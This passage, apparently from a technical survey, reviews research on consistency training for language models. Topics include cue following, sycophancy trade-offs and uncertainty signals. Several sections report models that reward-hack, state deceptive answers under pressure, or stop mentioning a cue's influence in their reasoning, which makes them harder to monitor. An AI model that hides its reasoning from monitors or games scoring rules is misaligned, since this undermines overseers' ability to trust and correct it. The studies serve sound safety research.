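$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2, \qquad D = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

$V$ is the total spread around the average state $\bar h$. The $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal directions of the states, and $D$ is the effective number of directions in which the states differ. Variances of 4, 4, 4 and 4 give $D = 4$, while 13, 1, 1 and 1 have the same total but give $D$ of about 1.5. Because $D$ also depends on $N$, the baseline is the original model run on the same questions. A fall in $V$ alone may be harmless, since each layer normalises its input, but a large fall in $D$ is more worrying.

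Both numbers can look normal when training has merged the states of only a few similar questions. A developer can test for this with triples, such as "Which team beat Spain?", "Which team did Spain beat?" and a new paraphrase of the first, "Who defeated Spain?" The paraphrase's state should be closer to the first question's state than to the second's. The score is the share of triples that pass. Guessing gives 50%, and shrinking all distances by the same factor doesn't change the score. If the score stays high while the model's answers to such questions get worse, later layers are probably failing to use a distinction that is still present in earlier ones.

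### Do trained models still follow correct cues?

Gupta and colleagues tested how consistency training changes a model's response to cues that name the right option. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT, using the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions for every method. The papers that introduced these methods each used different data and tested only cues that name a wrong option.

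They also wrote down predictions before each experiment, in a file they only added to. Of the 27 scored outcomes, 14 matched the predictions. This record is weaker than a full preregistration, because they wrote later predictions after seeing earlier results and nobody outside the project can verify the timestamps. But it separates planned tests from patterns they noticed afterwards.

The main test used 400 new questions, with six wordings of the cue in four positions. Two rates describe a model's behaviour:

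- Harmful-cue following is the share of questions, among those the model answers correctly without a cue, on which a cue for a wrong option makes it choose that option.
- Helpful-cue following is the share of questions, among those it answers wrongly without a cue, on which a cue for the correct option makes it answer correctly.

The harmful drop and the helpful drop are the amounts by which training lowers the corresponding rates. Gupta and colleagues call a method selective if the harmful drop is at least 0.05 and the helpful drop is at most half the harmful drop.

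For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and 100 wrongly, and training doesn't change which ones. Before training, it follows wrong cues on 60 of the questions it gets right and correct cues on 70 of those it gets wrong. After training, it follows wrong cues on only 20, so the harmful drop is 0.40. The method is selective if the model still follows correct cues on 55, a helpful drop of 0.15, but not if it follows them on only 25, a helpful drop of 0.45.

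None of the four methods came close to meeting the criterion:

| Model and method | Harmful drop | Helpful drop | Helpful drop divided by harmful drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 0.304 | 0.384 | 1.26 |
| Gemma, ACT | 0.252 | 0.309 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 0.212 | 0.280 | 1.32 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 0.377 | 0.416 | 1.10 |
| Llama, BCT | 0.041 | 0.146 | 3.55 |
| Llama, ACT | 0.186 | 0.247 | 1.33 |
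| Llama, AttCT | 0.171 | 0.232 | 1.36 |
| Llama, RMCT | 0.380 | 0.473 | 1.24 |

The ratios slightly overstate the damage, because the original models followed correct cues more often, so their rates could fall further. If each drop is calculated as a percentage of the original rate, the ratios lie between 0.84 and 1.06, except for Llama BCT at 2.30. All are still far above one half. The researchers had predicted that every method would make models follow helpful cues less often, but they calculated these ratios only after seeing the results.

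The criterion measures the two rates on different questions, so a model that trusts the user whenever it is unsure would pass, even though it would also follow wrong cues on every question it can't answer. A further test avoids this problem by giving both kinds of cue on the same questions, all of which the model gets wrong without a cue. Before training, the models followed correct cues 58% to 66% of the time and wrong ones 56% to 59%. After training, they followed correct cues 5% to 24% of the time and wrong ones 4% to 17%. When the cue came before the options, training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones.

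This may not be a fault, because the loss rewards ignoring unsupported opinions. The original models also barely distinguished right cues from wrong ones on these questions, so training could not have made them much less selective. Still, the result is a reason not to treat fewer wrong answers under wrong cues as evidence of better judgment. A separate test is needed to find out whether a trained model also ignores evidence.

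### Targets that depend on whether the cue is right

Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT selective by changing its targets. Their Bayes-BCT treats the cue as evidence that is right with probability $r$. For a question with $K$ options, it samples the target from

$$\text{target}(a) \propto p_0(a)\,L(a), \qquad L(a) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the cue names } a\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-r}{K-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

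where $p_0$ is the original model's distribution without the cue. In the earlier example, A had a probability of 0.7 and each other option 0.1. If the cue names B and $r$ is 0.8, B rises to 0.57 and A falls to 0.33.

On Gemma, this reduced the harmful drop from 0.304 with ordinary BCT to 0.191 and the helpful drop from 0.384 to 0.276, and the ratio got worse. The choice of $r$ may explain part of the failure. The training cues were right only 20% of the time, about chance, and with $r = 0.2$ the target for A would be 0.72, almost the same as with no cue. An accurate estimate of the cue's reliability would therefore have made the method almost the same as ordinary BCT.

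The version that used an answer key, described earlier, came closer but also failed, with a ratio of 1.06 on Gemma. It may have had too few examples, because dropping the unsuitable pairs left only about 690 of the 1,213 questions. One hopeful result came from the same-question test, where Gemma followed correct cues 21% of the time and wrong ones 11% after this training, compared with 61% and 58% before. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced harmful-cue following.

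### The cue circuit after training

Earlier work by Gupta, Zhang and Jin identified a small circuit of attention heads through which a cue affects the answer. Some heads attend to the cue, and others pass its effect on to the output. The new study used seven such heads in Gemma and three in Llama, chosen before training, to test whether consistency training removes this circuit or only weakens it.

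The test used cases in which a model answered correctly without a cue but gave the cued letter with it. In the original models, patching the circuit heads at the answer position with activations from the run without the cue restored the correct answer in 81.8% of cases for Gemma and 65.0% for Llama. After consistency training, the share ranged from 59.8% to 91.0%. Patching random heads in the same layers restored the correct answer in at most 12.1% of cases.

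So the circuit still works on the cues that still cause errors. But training failed to prevent these errors, so they can't show how it prevented the others. The replacement activations may also encode the correct answer. A stronger control would use heads that matter as much for questions without cues.

To study the errors that training did prevent, the researchers copied attention weights from the trained model into the original, one block of layers at a time. With ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrections, while copying the block after it reproduced at most 8%, so these methods probably reduce what reaches the circuit. BCT showed the same pattern on Gemma, which is some evidence that it doesn't work in a completely different way. On Llama, however, copying the last block reproduced a quarter of BCT's corrections.

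An intact circuit might make the improvement easy to undo. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the trained models on 125 batches of ordinary instructions, cue following rose, but it also rose in the original models. On Gemma, the difference between the two increases was within noise for every method.

### Errors in measuring cue following

Some of the study's most practical findings concern mistakes that the researchers caught in their own measurements.

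They first read each answer from the probabilities at the first output position, without generating any text. Llama often writes "(B)" instead of "B", and their program ignored the single token that Llama's vocabulary has for the bracket and letter together. For Llama BCT, this reading disagreed with the generated answer on 19.7% of the prompts, compared with 6.9% for the original model. The error made BCT appear to increase the influence of cues it hadn't been trained on. Training can change how a model formats its answers, so a shortcut that works on the original model needs to be checked again on every trained version.

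A model that prefers one answer letter can appear to resist cues. Gemma trained with RMCT answered D on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that leans toward D will rarely follow a cue for A, B or C. To measure this effect, the researchers shifted the original model's letter frequencies to match those of the RMCT model. This shift alone reduced the rate at which the original model followed harmful cues from about 0.50 to 0.34. With this correction, RMCT's advantage over BCT on untrained types of cue nearly disappeared on Gemma, though not on Llama. Evaluations should therefore report how often a model gives each letter and use cues that name every option equally often.

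The last problem came from merging LoRA adapters into the original weights, a common way to simplify deployment. The merged weights were in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds heavily. Just above 1, its values are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. The researchers had set limits on how much a model could change: different answers on at most 1% of the test prompts, and a change of at most 0.02 in any main result. Of 51 trained models, 48 exceeded at least one of these limits. Most changes to the main results were small, but merging weakened RMCT, probably because rounding erased part of its small updates. Developers should test the exact weights they intend to deploy.

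### Accepting evidence and corrections

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on dialogues in which two language models argue over trivia questions. One version learned only to resist wrong arguments. A balanced version also learned to accept right ones. In half of the test dialogues, the model had to keep a correct answer, and in the other half it had to give up a wrong one. The table gives accuracy on each half:

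| Model | Keeps correct answer: before | Resist-only | Balanced | Accepts correction: before | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.3% | 64.7% | 53.0% | 65.6% | 22.4% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 54.7% | 61.7% | 59.2% | 19.4% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.5% | 50.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% | 13.7% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training made all three models reject most corrections, which a stability test would not have shown. When the researchers asked the original 70B model whether it was sure, its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only model's accuracy barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.5%, but it started much lower, partly because some training runs had taught the model to refuse to answer. The balanced model stayed at about 73%.

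The balanced 8B model seems to have learned to compare how plausible the two answers are. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one were enough to predict 96% of its decisions to switch or stay. Gupta and colleagues' targets didn't teach this form of selectivity. The model only has to recognise the right answer, not produce it unaided. It would still choose a wrong answer that sounds plausible, and because the test dialogues came from the same procedure as the training data, it could perform worse on other material.

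*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) separates pressure from evidence more cleanly. After the model's first answer, the user either suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, or supplies a reference note that supports the correct answer. Training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO to withstand pressure had very different effects on different tasks. In fact verification, the rate at which the model gave in to pressure fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected itself from the notes fell by 53.7 points. On questions about obscure people and things, the model gave in 41.9 points less often and used the notes 9.6 points more often.

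The trade-off is common but not inevitable. Training on both kinds of example largely removed it in fact verification, where Llama gave in 26.4 points less often and used the notes slightly more. Other models still had trade-offs on one to three of the four datasets, though some were tiny, with losses as small as 1.2 points.

Their evidence test includes only questions that the model first got wrong, so a model that changes its answer whenever the user writes again would look responsive to evidence. Comparing the results with those for an irrelevant note of the same length would show how many changes depend on the content. Even before training, presenting a note as the user's own claim lowered the average correction rate by 7 to 15 points, so a developer should also test notes with and without that attribution.

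Sycophancy and the adoption of useful information are also linked in models without further training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared open-weight models with and without system prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy. The rate at which the models sycophantically followed a user had a correlation of 0.90 with the rate at which they adopted useful information.

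This research suggests adding valid corrections to the consistency training data. If a prompt includes "Correction: the journey took 3 hours", the target would be the model's answer to a clean prompt that gives the journey time as 3 hours. The model then can't reduce its loss by ignoring every remark from the user.

### What general benchmarks miss

Consistency training often lowers general accuracy only slightly, if at all. In the MMLU results from Irpan and colleagues, the effects of BCT and ACT ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.9. Gupta and colleagues found that accuracy without cues fell by at most 5 points on their own test. On 1,000 MMLU questions, however, BCT lowered Gemma's accuracy from 59.6% to 51.2%, while ACT and AttCT left it almost unchanged. Irpan and colleagues had trained the same model with BCT without lowering its accuracy. The two recipes differed in several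 ways, including the training data and which parts of each example counted toward the training loss, so the drop is probably avoidable.

However, MMLU consists of isolated questions, with no system prompts, corrections or pairs of prompts that differ only slightly. A model could therefore become much less responsive to context without its score dropping. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have learned to ignore too much and that their tests weren't exhaustive.

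*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) gives the clearest example. It studies two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that knew the correct answer but stated a false one when a system prompt pressured them to, for example by telling them to please the user. One method uses the same kind of target as BCT. The paper's alternative, pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT), adds a short passage to the reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it. PACT also trains on ordinary system prompts, with the model's original responses as targets.

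| Measure | QwQ: before | BCT-style | PACT | R1-Distill: before | BCT-style | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 66.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 50.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| System-prompt instructions followed | 94.2% | 74.8% | 93.6% | 82.4% | 54.8% | 81.4% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 | 2 | 28 | 28 | 2 | 25 |
| Agreement with a user who is right | 91.5% | 76.3% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
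| Change in school mathematics (GSM8K), points | | +4.0 | −3.7 | | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Change in MMLU, points | | +0.7 | −0.7 | | +1.0 | −0.3 |

The BCT-style models had largely stopped using their system prompts, even though they look completely successful on deception, mathematics and MMLU. QwQ's compliance with an instruction never to use commas, for instance, fell from 100% before training to 20% afterwards. This is probably because the targets came from runs without the pressuring prompt, so training rewarded reasoning as if that prompt weren't there. Under pressure, QwQ's reasoning mentioned the user in 99.8% of cases before training and 34% after. Each result comes from a single training run, but the drops are large and appear in both models.

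The mathematics and MMLU tests had only 300 questions each. With that few questions, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so these tests could also have missed a modest loss of general ability.

PACT restored the use of system prompts but not agreement with users who are right. Tang and Khanna attribute this to questions the model can't answer alone, where they say it can't tell correct suggestions from false ones. Their figures suggest that it partly can. On these questions, the original QwQ accepted 82% of correct suggestions and 58% of false ones. After PACT, it accepted 30% and 4%. It accepted far fewer suggestions overall, but those it did accept were more likely to be correct.

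## When agreement hides an error, an ambiguity or an influence

Disagreement between a model's answers to different wordings of a question is sometimes the only visible sign that the question is ambiguous. Suppose a model is given the prompt "The club shuts at 2 am every night and closes for good on 31 May. When is the club closing?" and answers "2 am" to six wordings of the question and "31 May" to four others. Both answers are defensible, and a program that compares them could ask the user which one they want. If a developer trains the model on its majority answer, it answers "2 am" to all ten wordings. The program then finds no disagreement and won't ask the user, even though the question is still ambiguous.

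### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

*Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026), a study of vision-language models and recoloured medical images, describes two ways to collect disagreement. Self-consistency samples several answers to the same input. Test-time augmentation alters the input and measures how much the predictions spread. The study's own score is the total entropy minus the average entropy. For $K$ versions of a prompt with answer distributions $p_i$ and average $\bar p$, that is

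$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

where $H$ is entropy. If the model is fully confident under each of the ten wordings about the club, every $H(p_i)$ is 0, the average distribution is 0.6 and 0.4, and $D$ is 0.67.

This $D$ is another way of writing the Jensen–Shannon divergence used in the symmetric losses. A developer who trains with that divergence as a loss therefore minimises the same quantity that someone else might use to detect doubt.

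*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) applies the same subtraction to ambiguity, but adds clarifications to the question instead of rewording it. Suppose adding "tonight" gives the answer "2 am" a probability of 0.9, and adding "permanently" gives "31 May" the same probability. The total entropy is 0.693, and the average entropy after clarification is 0.325. The difference, 0.368, measures the ambiguity, and most of the remainder reflects gaps in the model's knowledge.

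*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) calculates separate scores for uncertainty from the prompt's phrasing, gaps in knowledge and randomness in decoding. It treats a high phrasing score as a sign that the question is underspecified and the user should clarify it. It warns that these sources overlap, since an ambiguous prompt can also make decoding more variable.

The signal is imperfect even before any training. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that measures based on answers partly reflect the model's knowledge, a problem it calls epistemic leakage. If the prompt about the club had left out both facts, the model might answer "I don't know" to both clarified questions, and the original question would seem to need no clarification. Comparing the possible interpretations directly avoids this problem. With paraphrases, a model can also react to wording even when the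 question is clear and it knows the answer.

### What remains of the signal after training

How much information survives depends on the training target. For the ten confident wordings:

| Training | Disagreement between wordings | Average entropy within one wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0 |
| Toward the average distribution | 0 | 0.67 |
| On the majority answer | 0 | 0 |

Training toward the average moves the uncertainty from differences between wordings into the probabilities for each wording. The model now gives "2 am" a probability of 0.6 under every wording, so a program can still find the ambiguity by reading the probabilities or sampling repeatedly. Neither method works after training on the majority answer. BCT copies the model's uncertainty on the reference prompt, which in this example is none.

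No published test seems to measure these signals before and after consistency training, so the table shows what would happen if training succeeded completely. In practice, some disagreement would remain, but a developer couldn't assume that it still shows which questions are doubtful.

A second model can supply some of the missing information. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Disagreement between models separated wrong answers from right ones best when a model's own samples agreed, and consistency training makes such agreement more common. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model, which requires only one pass through the second model. This measure detected errors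 better than the first model's own uncertainty on general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics.

Neither method helps if both models make the same mistake. Two models can also agree on "2 am" because both used the more common reading of "closing", so their agreement is weak evidence that a question has only one meaning.

### Training models that already misbehave

The majority-vote example about Australia's capital showed how training can entrench a wrong answer. Africa and Mani tested whether it can entrench bad behaviour in the same way. (Theirs is the experiment mentioned earlier under the title *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*.)

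They produced 108 misaligned models by fine-tuning open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults:

- reward hacking
- sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem
- a spurious correlation, in which the model treats the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign of a good rating
- emergent misalignment, in which training on risky financial advice leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects

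They then applied seven consistency methods and measured each fault again. Five of the methods fine-tune a model on its own answers after some form of selection or editing. One keeps the most confident of three samples, for instance, and another asks the model to improve its draft. The other two are BCT and ACT. A control model learned from its own most probable answers without any selection. The table shows average changes in percentage points for the models with up to 20 billion parameters:

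| Fault | Rate before | Five selection and editing methods | ACT | BCT | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

Results varied widely between runs, so the direction of change is more reliable than the averages. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, while reward hacking fell in 63% and emergent misalignment in 72%.

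Some of the large apparent improvement from ACT and BCT could be due to damage to the model. MMLU accuracy averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other methods and 25% for guessing. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to exploit a scoring rule. However, other MMLU averages in the paper don't fit these figures, and the MMLU scoring itself may be at fault.

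Africa and Mani prove that keeping the highest-scoring of several answers strengthens a fault when high-scoring answers show it more often, and weakens it when they show it less often. This condition rarely applied in their data, where the share of faulty answers usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. In one test of reward hacking, training on a single answer worked about as well as choosing from up to 16.

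Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in distribution. The training answers differ from what the model would otherwise write, and learning from them changes its behaviour whichever candidate the method picks. The control supports this for reward hacking, which fell by nearly as much without selection, but not for sycophancy, which rose under four of the five selection and editing methods and didn't rise in the control. They therefore think that selection and editing do contribute to sycophancy, and they acknowledge that their causal account is incomplete.

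They also suggest that consistency training strengthens stable behaviour and weakens erratic behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The training answers written by an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This evidence is only indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to different prompts.

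Africa and Mani's explanation for why BCT and ACT increased sycophancy is less convincing. Irpan and colleagues had found that these methods reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their own models already being sycophantic, so that the models' answers to the reference prompts were often sycophantic too. But the reference prompt in their printed example just asks for a greatest common divisor and doesn't include a user's answer that the model could agree with.

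Two comparisons limit how far the results extend. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the five selection and editing methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base model but left it unchanged in the version already trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what most people use. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking *rose* in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Developers therefore can't safely predict the effect on a large model from tests on a small one.

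Only three of the seven methods compare different versions of a prompt, and none uses ordinary paraphrases. The experiment is good evidence that consistency training can strengthen a fault, but it doesn't show how often paraphrase training would do so.

### When a model stops mentioning the cue

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that a cue influenced its answer. BCT can remove this evidence because its target response comes from a prompt without the cue and so never mentions the cue. Suppose the model writes "The argument for B seems convincing" and answers B, when the target answer is A. BCT makes both the sentence and the answer B less probable. The model can remove much of the loss by dropping the sentence while still answering B, especially if the reasoning has hundreds of tokens and the answer only one.

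Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B on prompts that included someone else's argument for a wrong option. They then tested the models on very hard multiple-choice questions, using that cue and five others, such as a stated preference or a wrong answer planted in the model's previous turn. For the questions where the cue switched the answer to the suggested option, they counted how often the response included any text that would make no sense without the cue.

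BCT substantially lowered this rate in both models, both for the trained cue and on average across the other five. A control trained only on prompts without cues stayed close to the original rate, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop.

Some of the drop may still occur because training changes which questions are counted. The researchers sampled one answer with the cue and one without, so some answers switched by chance, and there is less reason to mention a cue that had no effect. Suppose that before training 30 answers switch, 20 because of the cue and 10 by chance, and only the 20 mention the cue, a rate of 67%. If training prevents 16 of those 20 switches, the rate falls to 4 in 14, or 29%, although no response hides the cue's influence. But the same effect would apply to any other method that made the model follow cues less, and the researchers' own method mostly avoided the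 drop.

That method is the rate matching (RMCT) that Gupta and colleagues included in their comparison. It samples $N$ responses to each prompt, and a classifier $T$ marks each response as 1 if it chooses the suggested option and 0 otherwise. If $p_x$ is the share of ones for the prompt with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share for the reference prompt, response $y_i$ earns the reward

$$r_i = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})\,\big(T(x, y_i) - p_x\big)$$

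If the model chooses the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, each response that chooses it gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21. Every other response gets −0.35 × −0.4, or +0.14, so reinforcement learning makes those responses more likely. When the two rates match, all rewards are zero. The formula doesn't include the reasoning, so mentioning the cue doesn't lower the reward.

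RMCT reduced switching less than BCT did on the trained cue. On the five untrained cues, the two methods were equally effective in Llama, but only RMCT helped on average in GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because BCT made that model follow the planted earlier answer more often. After RMCT, GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less often, but neither model mentioned any of the untrained cues significantly less often.

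RMCT needed only 64 training questions, but it generated 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in total. The study covers just two models and one kind of task. Its measure counts even indirect references to a cue, so it probably overstates what a person or program monitoring the reasoning would notice. Imran and colleagues warn that rewards based only on the final answer can still change the reasoning indirectly. They suggest a developer could add a separate reward for mentioning a cue.

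### The case for consistency as a general goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should pursue consistency much more widely. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, but some failures are visible only when several answers are compared. In their example, a model answers "Yes—you should not eat too much" when a user asks whether the flavouring MSG is harmful, and also answers "Yes" when a user asks whether it is safe. Each reply might pass on its own, but the two contradict each other.

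Pres and colleagues propose a general function that scores a set of prompts and answers together. When the prompts are related in a certain way, the answers must be related in a corresponding way, which can be something other than sameness. For example, two contradictory statements should get opposite verdicts, and a model's stated confidence should match how often it is right. One framework would then cover sycophancy, paraphrases, factual contradictions and a model's descriptions of its own behaviour. They hope that such training would generalise to new relations, much as instruction tuning generalises to new instructions.

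They consider several objections:

- **Specifying the relations may be as hard as specifying good answers.** They reply that it is usually easier to judge whether two answers agree than to write a consistent answer.
- **A model could satisfy the score with vague, cautious answers that never contradict one another.** They recommend combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model moves from its original version.
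- **Consistency might make a model too rigid where context matters.** They regard this as an open empirical question, and think some loss of accuracy could be worthwhile for a model that explains itself reliably.
- **Researchers have often built structure into models by hand, only for larger general models to make it obsolete.** Their answer is that consistency training constrains behaviour and leaves the architecture alone.
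- **Strong consistency across many situations could encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself, which might help it behave strategically when someone is testing it.** They take this seriously and call for continued tests for deception, but expect consistent models to be easier to oversee.

Pres and colleagues say they don't want models to be perfectly consistent. Their argument is strongest for relations that specify when answers should differ, because a model can't satisfy those by giving everyone the same reply. The claim about oversight is weaker because it depends on training the model's explanations to be faithful, and Imran and colleagues' results suggest that training only the answers can make explanations less informative.

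### Safeguards

Besides filtering the reference answers, developers should correct any sycophancy or exploitation of scoring rules that their model shows on ordinary prompts before consistency training. Africa and Mani recommend this for sycophancy. Using answers from a stronger model is unreliable. When Africa and Mani replaced half of the training answers with ones from a 70-billion-parameter model, the reduction in reward hacking shrank by about nine tenths. They also advise repeating safety tests after training.

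Ambiguous prompts need different treatment from prompts that get different answers for other reasons. Clarifications can help tell them apart. For example, a question about when a place closes is ambiguous if the answers settle on "2 am" once it includes "tonight" and on "31 May" once it includes "permanently". If the answers still change with the wording after each clarification, the model is sensitive to wording or hasn't learned the answer.

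The developer can exclude the ambiguous questions or give all their wordings the same new target, such as "Do you mean tonight, or the date it closes for good?" Training then makes the model more consistent without hiding the ambiguity. The training data also needs clear questions with direct answers, or the model could learn to ask for clarification every time. It is worth measuring how often the model asks for clarification on both ambiguous and clear questions.

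Where several answers are reasonable, the target can be a distribution. Matching only the rate of one answer isn't enough. With a reference distribution of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 over options A to D, a variant with 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 has the same rate for B but usually gets a different answer. Imran and colleagues describe an extension that applies their reward to every option and so minimises

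$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \big(p_{x,k} - p_{\text{ref},k}\big)^2$$

which is 0.36 here and zero only when all four probabilities match. Their experiments use only the simpler version.

For subjective questions, people's answers can provide the distribution. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) trains a model to give a label and a confidence, and rewards it when the confidence reflects how much annotators disagreed. If 60% of annotators call a comment offensive, the ideal output is "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6. A developer could use that target for every paraphrase of the question.

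Finally, the developer should check that the program is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This requires questions with known answers. Suppose the program uses agreement across ten wordings as its confidence, and training raises average agreement from 70% to 98% but accuracy only from 68% to 70%. The program is then overconfident by 28 points, up from 2 before training.

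Average confidence can also look right while failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. A standard test measures the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Useful uncertainty scores give a result well above 0.5. If the model's answers agree across wordings on every question, all the scores tie and the result is exactly 0.5. A program that answers only when the model's answers agree would then give every wrong answer along with the right ones.

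## Testing invariance on kinds of change not seen in training

Users reword questions and add remarks in ways that no training set contains, so a developer needs to know how far consistency carries over to changes the model hasn't seen. It can carry over in four ways. Suppose training has taught a model to ignore "I think it's 80" when the remark comes before the earlier question about the train. A test can then change one of four things:

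| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | "I think it's 30" comes before a question about the price of six eggs |
| The wording | The user writes "My guess would be 80" |
| The position | "I think it's 80" comes after the question |
| The kind of change | The user adds no opinion, but the conversation already contains the answer "80" from the model |

Tests of the last three should use new questions too. Otherwise the model might pass by remembering that the answer is 75.

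### What a random split tests

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions in eight variants each and sets aside a random tenth of the 8,000 prompts for testing. Nearly every test question then also appears in training in some other variant. Splitting by question prevents this, but the training and test sets still contain the same eight kinds of change, in the same wordings and positions, so a good score shows only that consistency carries over to new questions.

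A test set described as "held-out" can still contain kinds of change seen in training. Gautam and colleagues report that ACT and AttCT nearly eliminated held-out sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues checked the evaluation code and found that the questions were new but the cues used the training templates. On that test, Llama 3.1 8B had a biased reasoning rate of 0.183 before training. Training on the original data lowered it to 0.003 with ACT and 0.005 with AttCT. When Gupta and colleagues trained on their own data, which doesn't contain those templates word for word, the rates were 0.057 and 0.062. That is a reduction of about two thirds, compared with about 98% for the original data. Wording may not explain the whole gap, since Gupta and colleagues' training set was also much smaller.

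### Leaving out one kind of change at a time

To test a new kind of change, a developer can train on every kind except one, test on the missing kind, and repeat this for each kind. Two more models provide a scale. One trains on all the kinds, and the other is a control trained only on the reference wording. Let $d$ be the share of variants whose answer differs from the answer to the reference prompt. The share of the benefit that transfers is

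$$T = \frac{d_{\text{control}} - d_{\text{without}}}{d_{\text{control}} - d_{\text{all}}}$$

where $d_{\text{without}}$ comes from the model that never saw the kind in question. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Kind tested | Original model | Control | Trained on the other kinds | Trained on all kinds | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 12% | 11% | 5% | 4% | 0.86 |
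| Syntax | 14% | 13% | 7% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Typing errors | 18% | 17% | 14% | 7% | 0.30 |
| Layout | 10% | 8% | 8% | 3% | 0 |
| Added opinion | 35% | 30% | 32% | 5% | −0.08 |

A random split would give only the column for all kinds, where training looks successful throughout. The column before it shows that this model would handle new synonyms but not a new layout. It also shows that training on rewordings made the model slightly more likely than the control to follow an opinion.

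The kinds of change must not overlap. A paraphrase that changes the syntax often replaces some words too, so holding out synonyms achieves little if the syntax examples contain many of them. The developer should also keep the number of training examples constant across runs and choose the learning rate without looking at results on the held-out kind. Five kinds require seven training runs, or 21 with three random seeds each. The same design works for positions.

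### New wordings and new positions

In the available tests, new wordings of a trained change cause few problems. Gupta and colleagues tested three wordings of the user's suggestion from the training family and three that never occurred in training. When the cue came before the question, ACT reduced Llama's tendency to follow harmful cues by 92% for the familiar wordings and 93% for the new ones. The other methods showed similarly small differences, except for BCT on Llama, which worked better on the new wordings. However, the training data contained 51 templates, so the new wordings may still have been fairly familiar.

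Gautam and colleagues found the same for a system prompt that triggers bad behaviour. They studied models fine-tuned with inoculation prompting, which pairs harmful advice with a system prompt describing the harmful trait, to confine the behaviour to that prompt. In three models trained on dangerous sports advice, restoring the prompt made 29% to 40% of responses misaligned. They then used BCT to train the models to answer with the prompt as they did without it. This reduced the rate to near zero, and to at most 3% for paraphrases of the prompt and for indirect prompts that never named the trait. On medical and financial advice, BCT failed notably only on a generic prompt that openly asked for malicious behaviour.

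In their persona experiment, BCT on biographical facts about Hitler stopped the model from adopting any of 43 other personas, and training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well. The test is less demanding than it seems, because the pool of training questions included all four test questions and only the personas were new.

Positions are a much bigger obstacle. Gupta and colleagues trained every method with the cue before the question and then moved it. The table shows how much of the original harmful-cue following each method removed:

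| Model and method | Before the question (trained) | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
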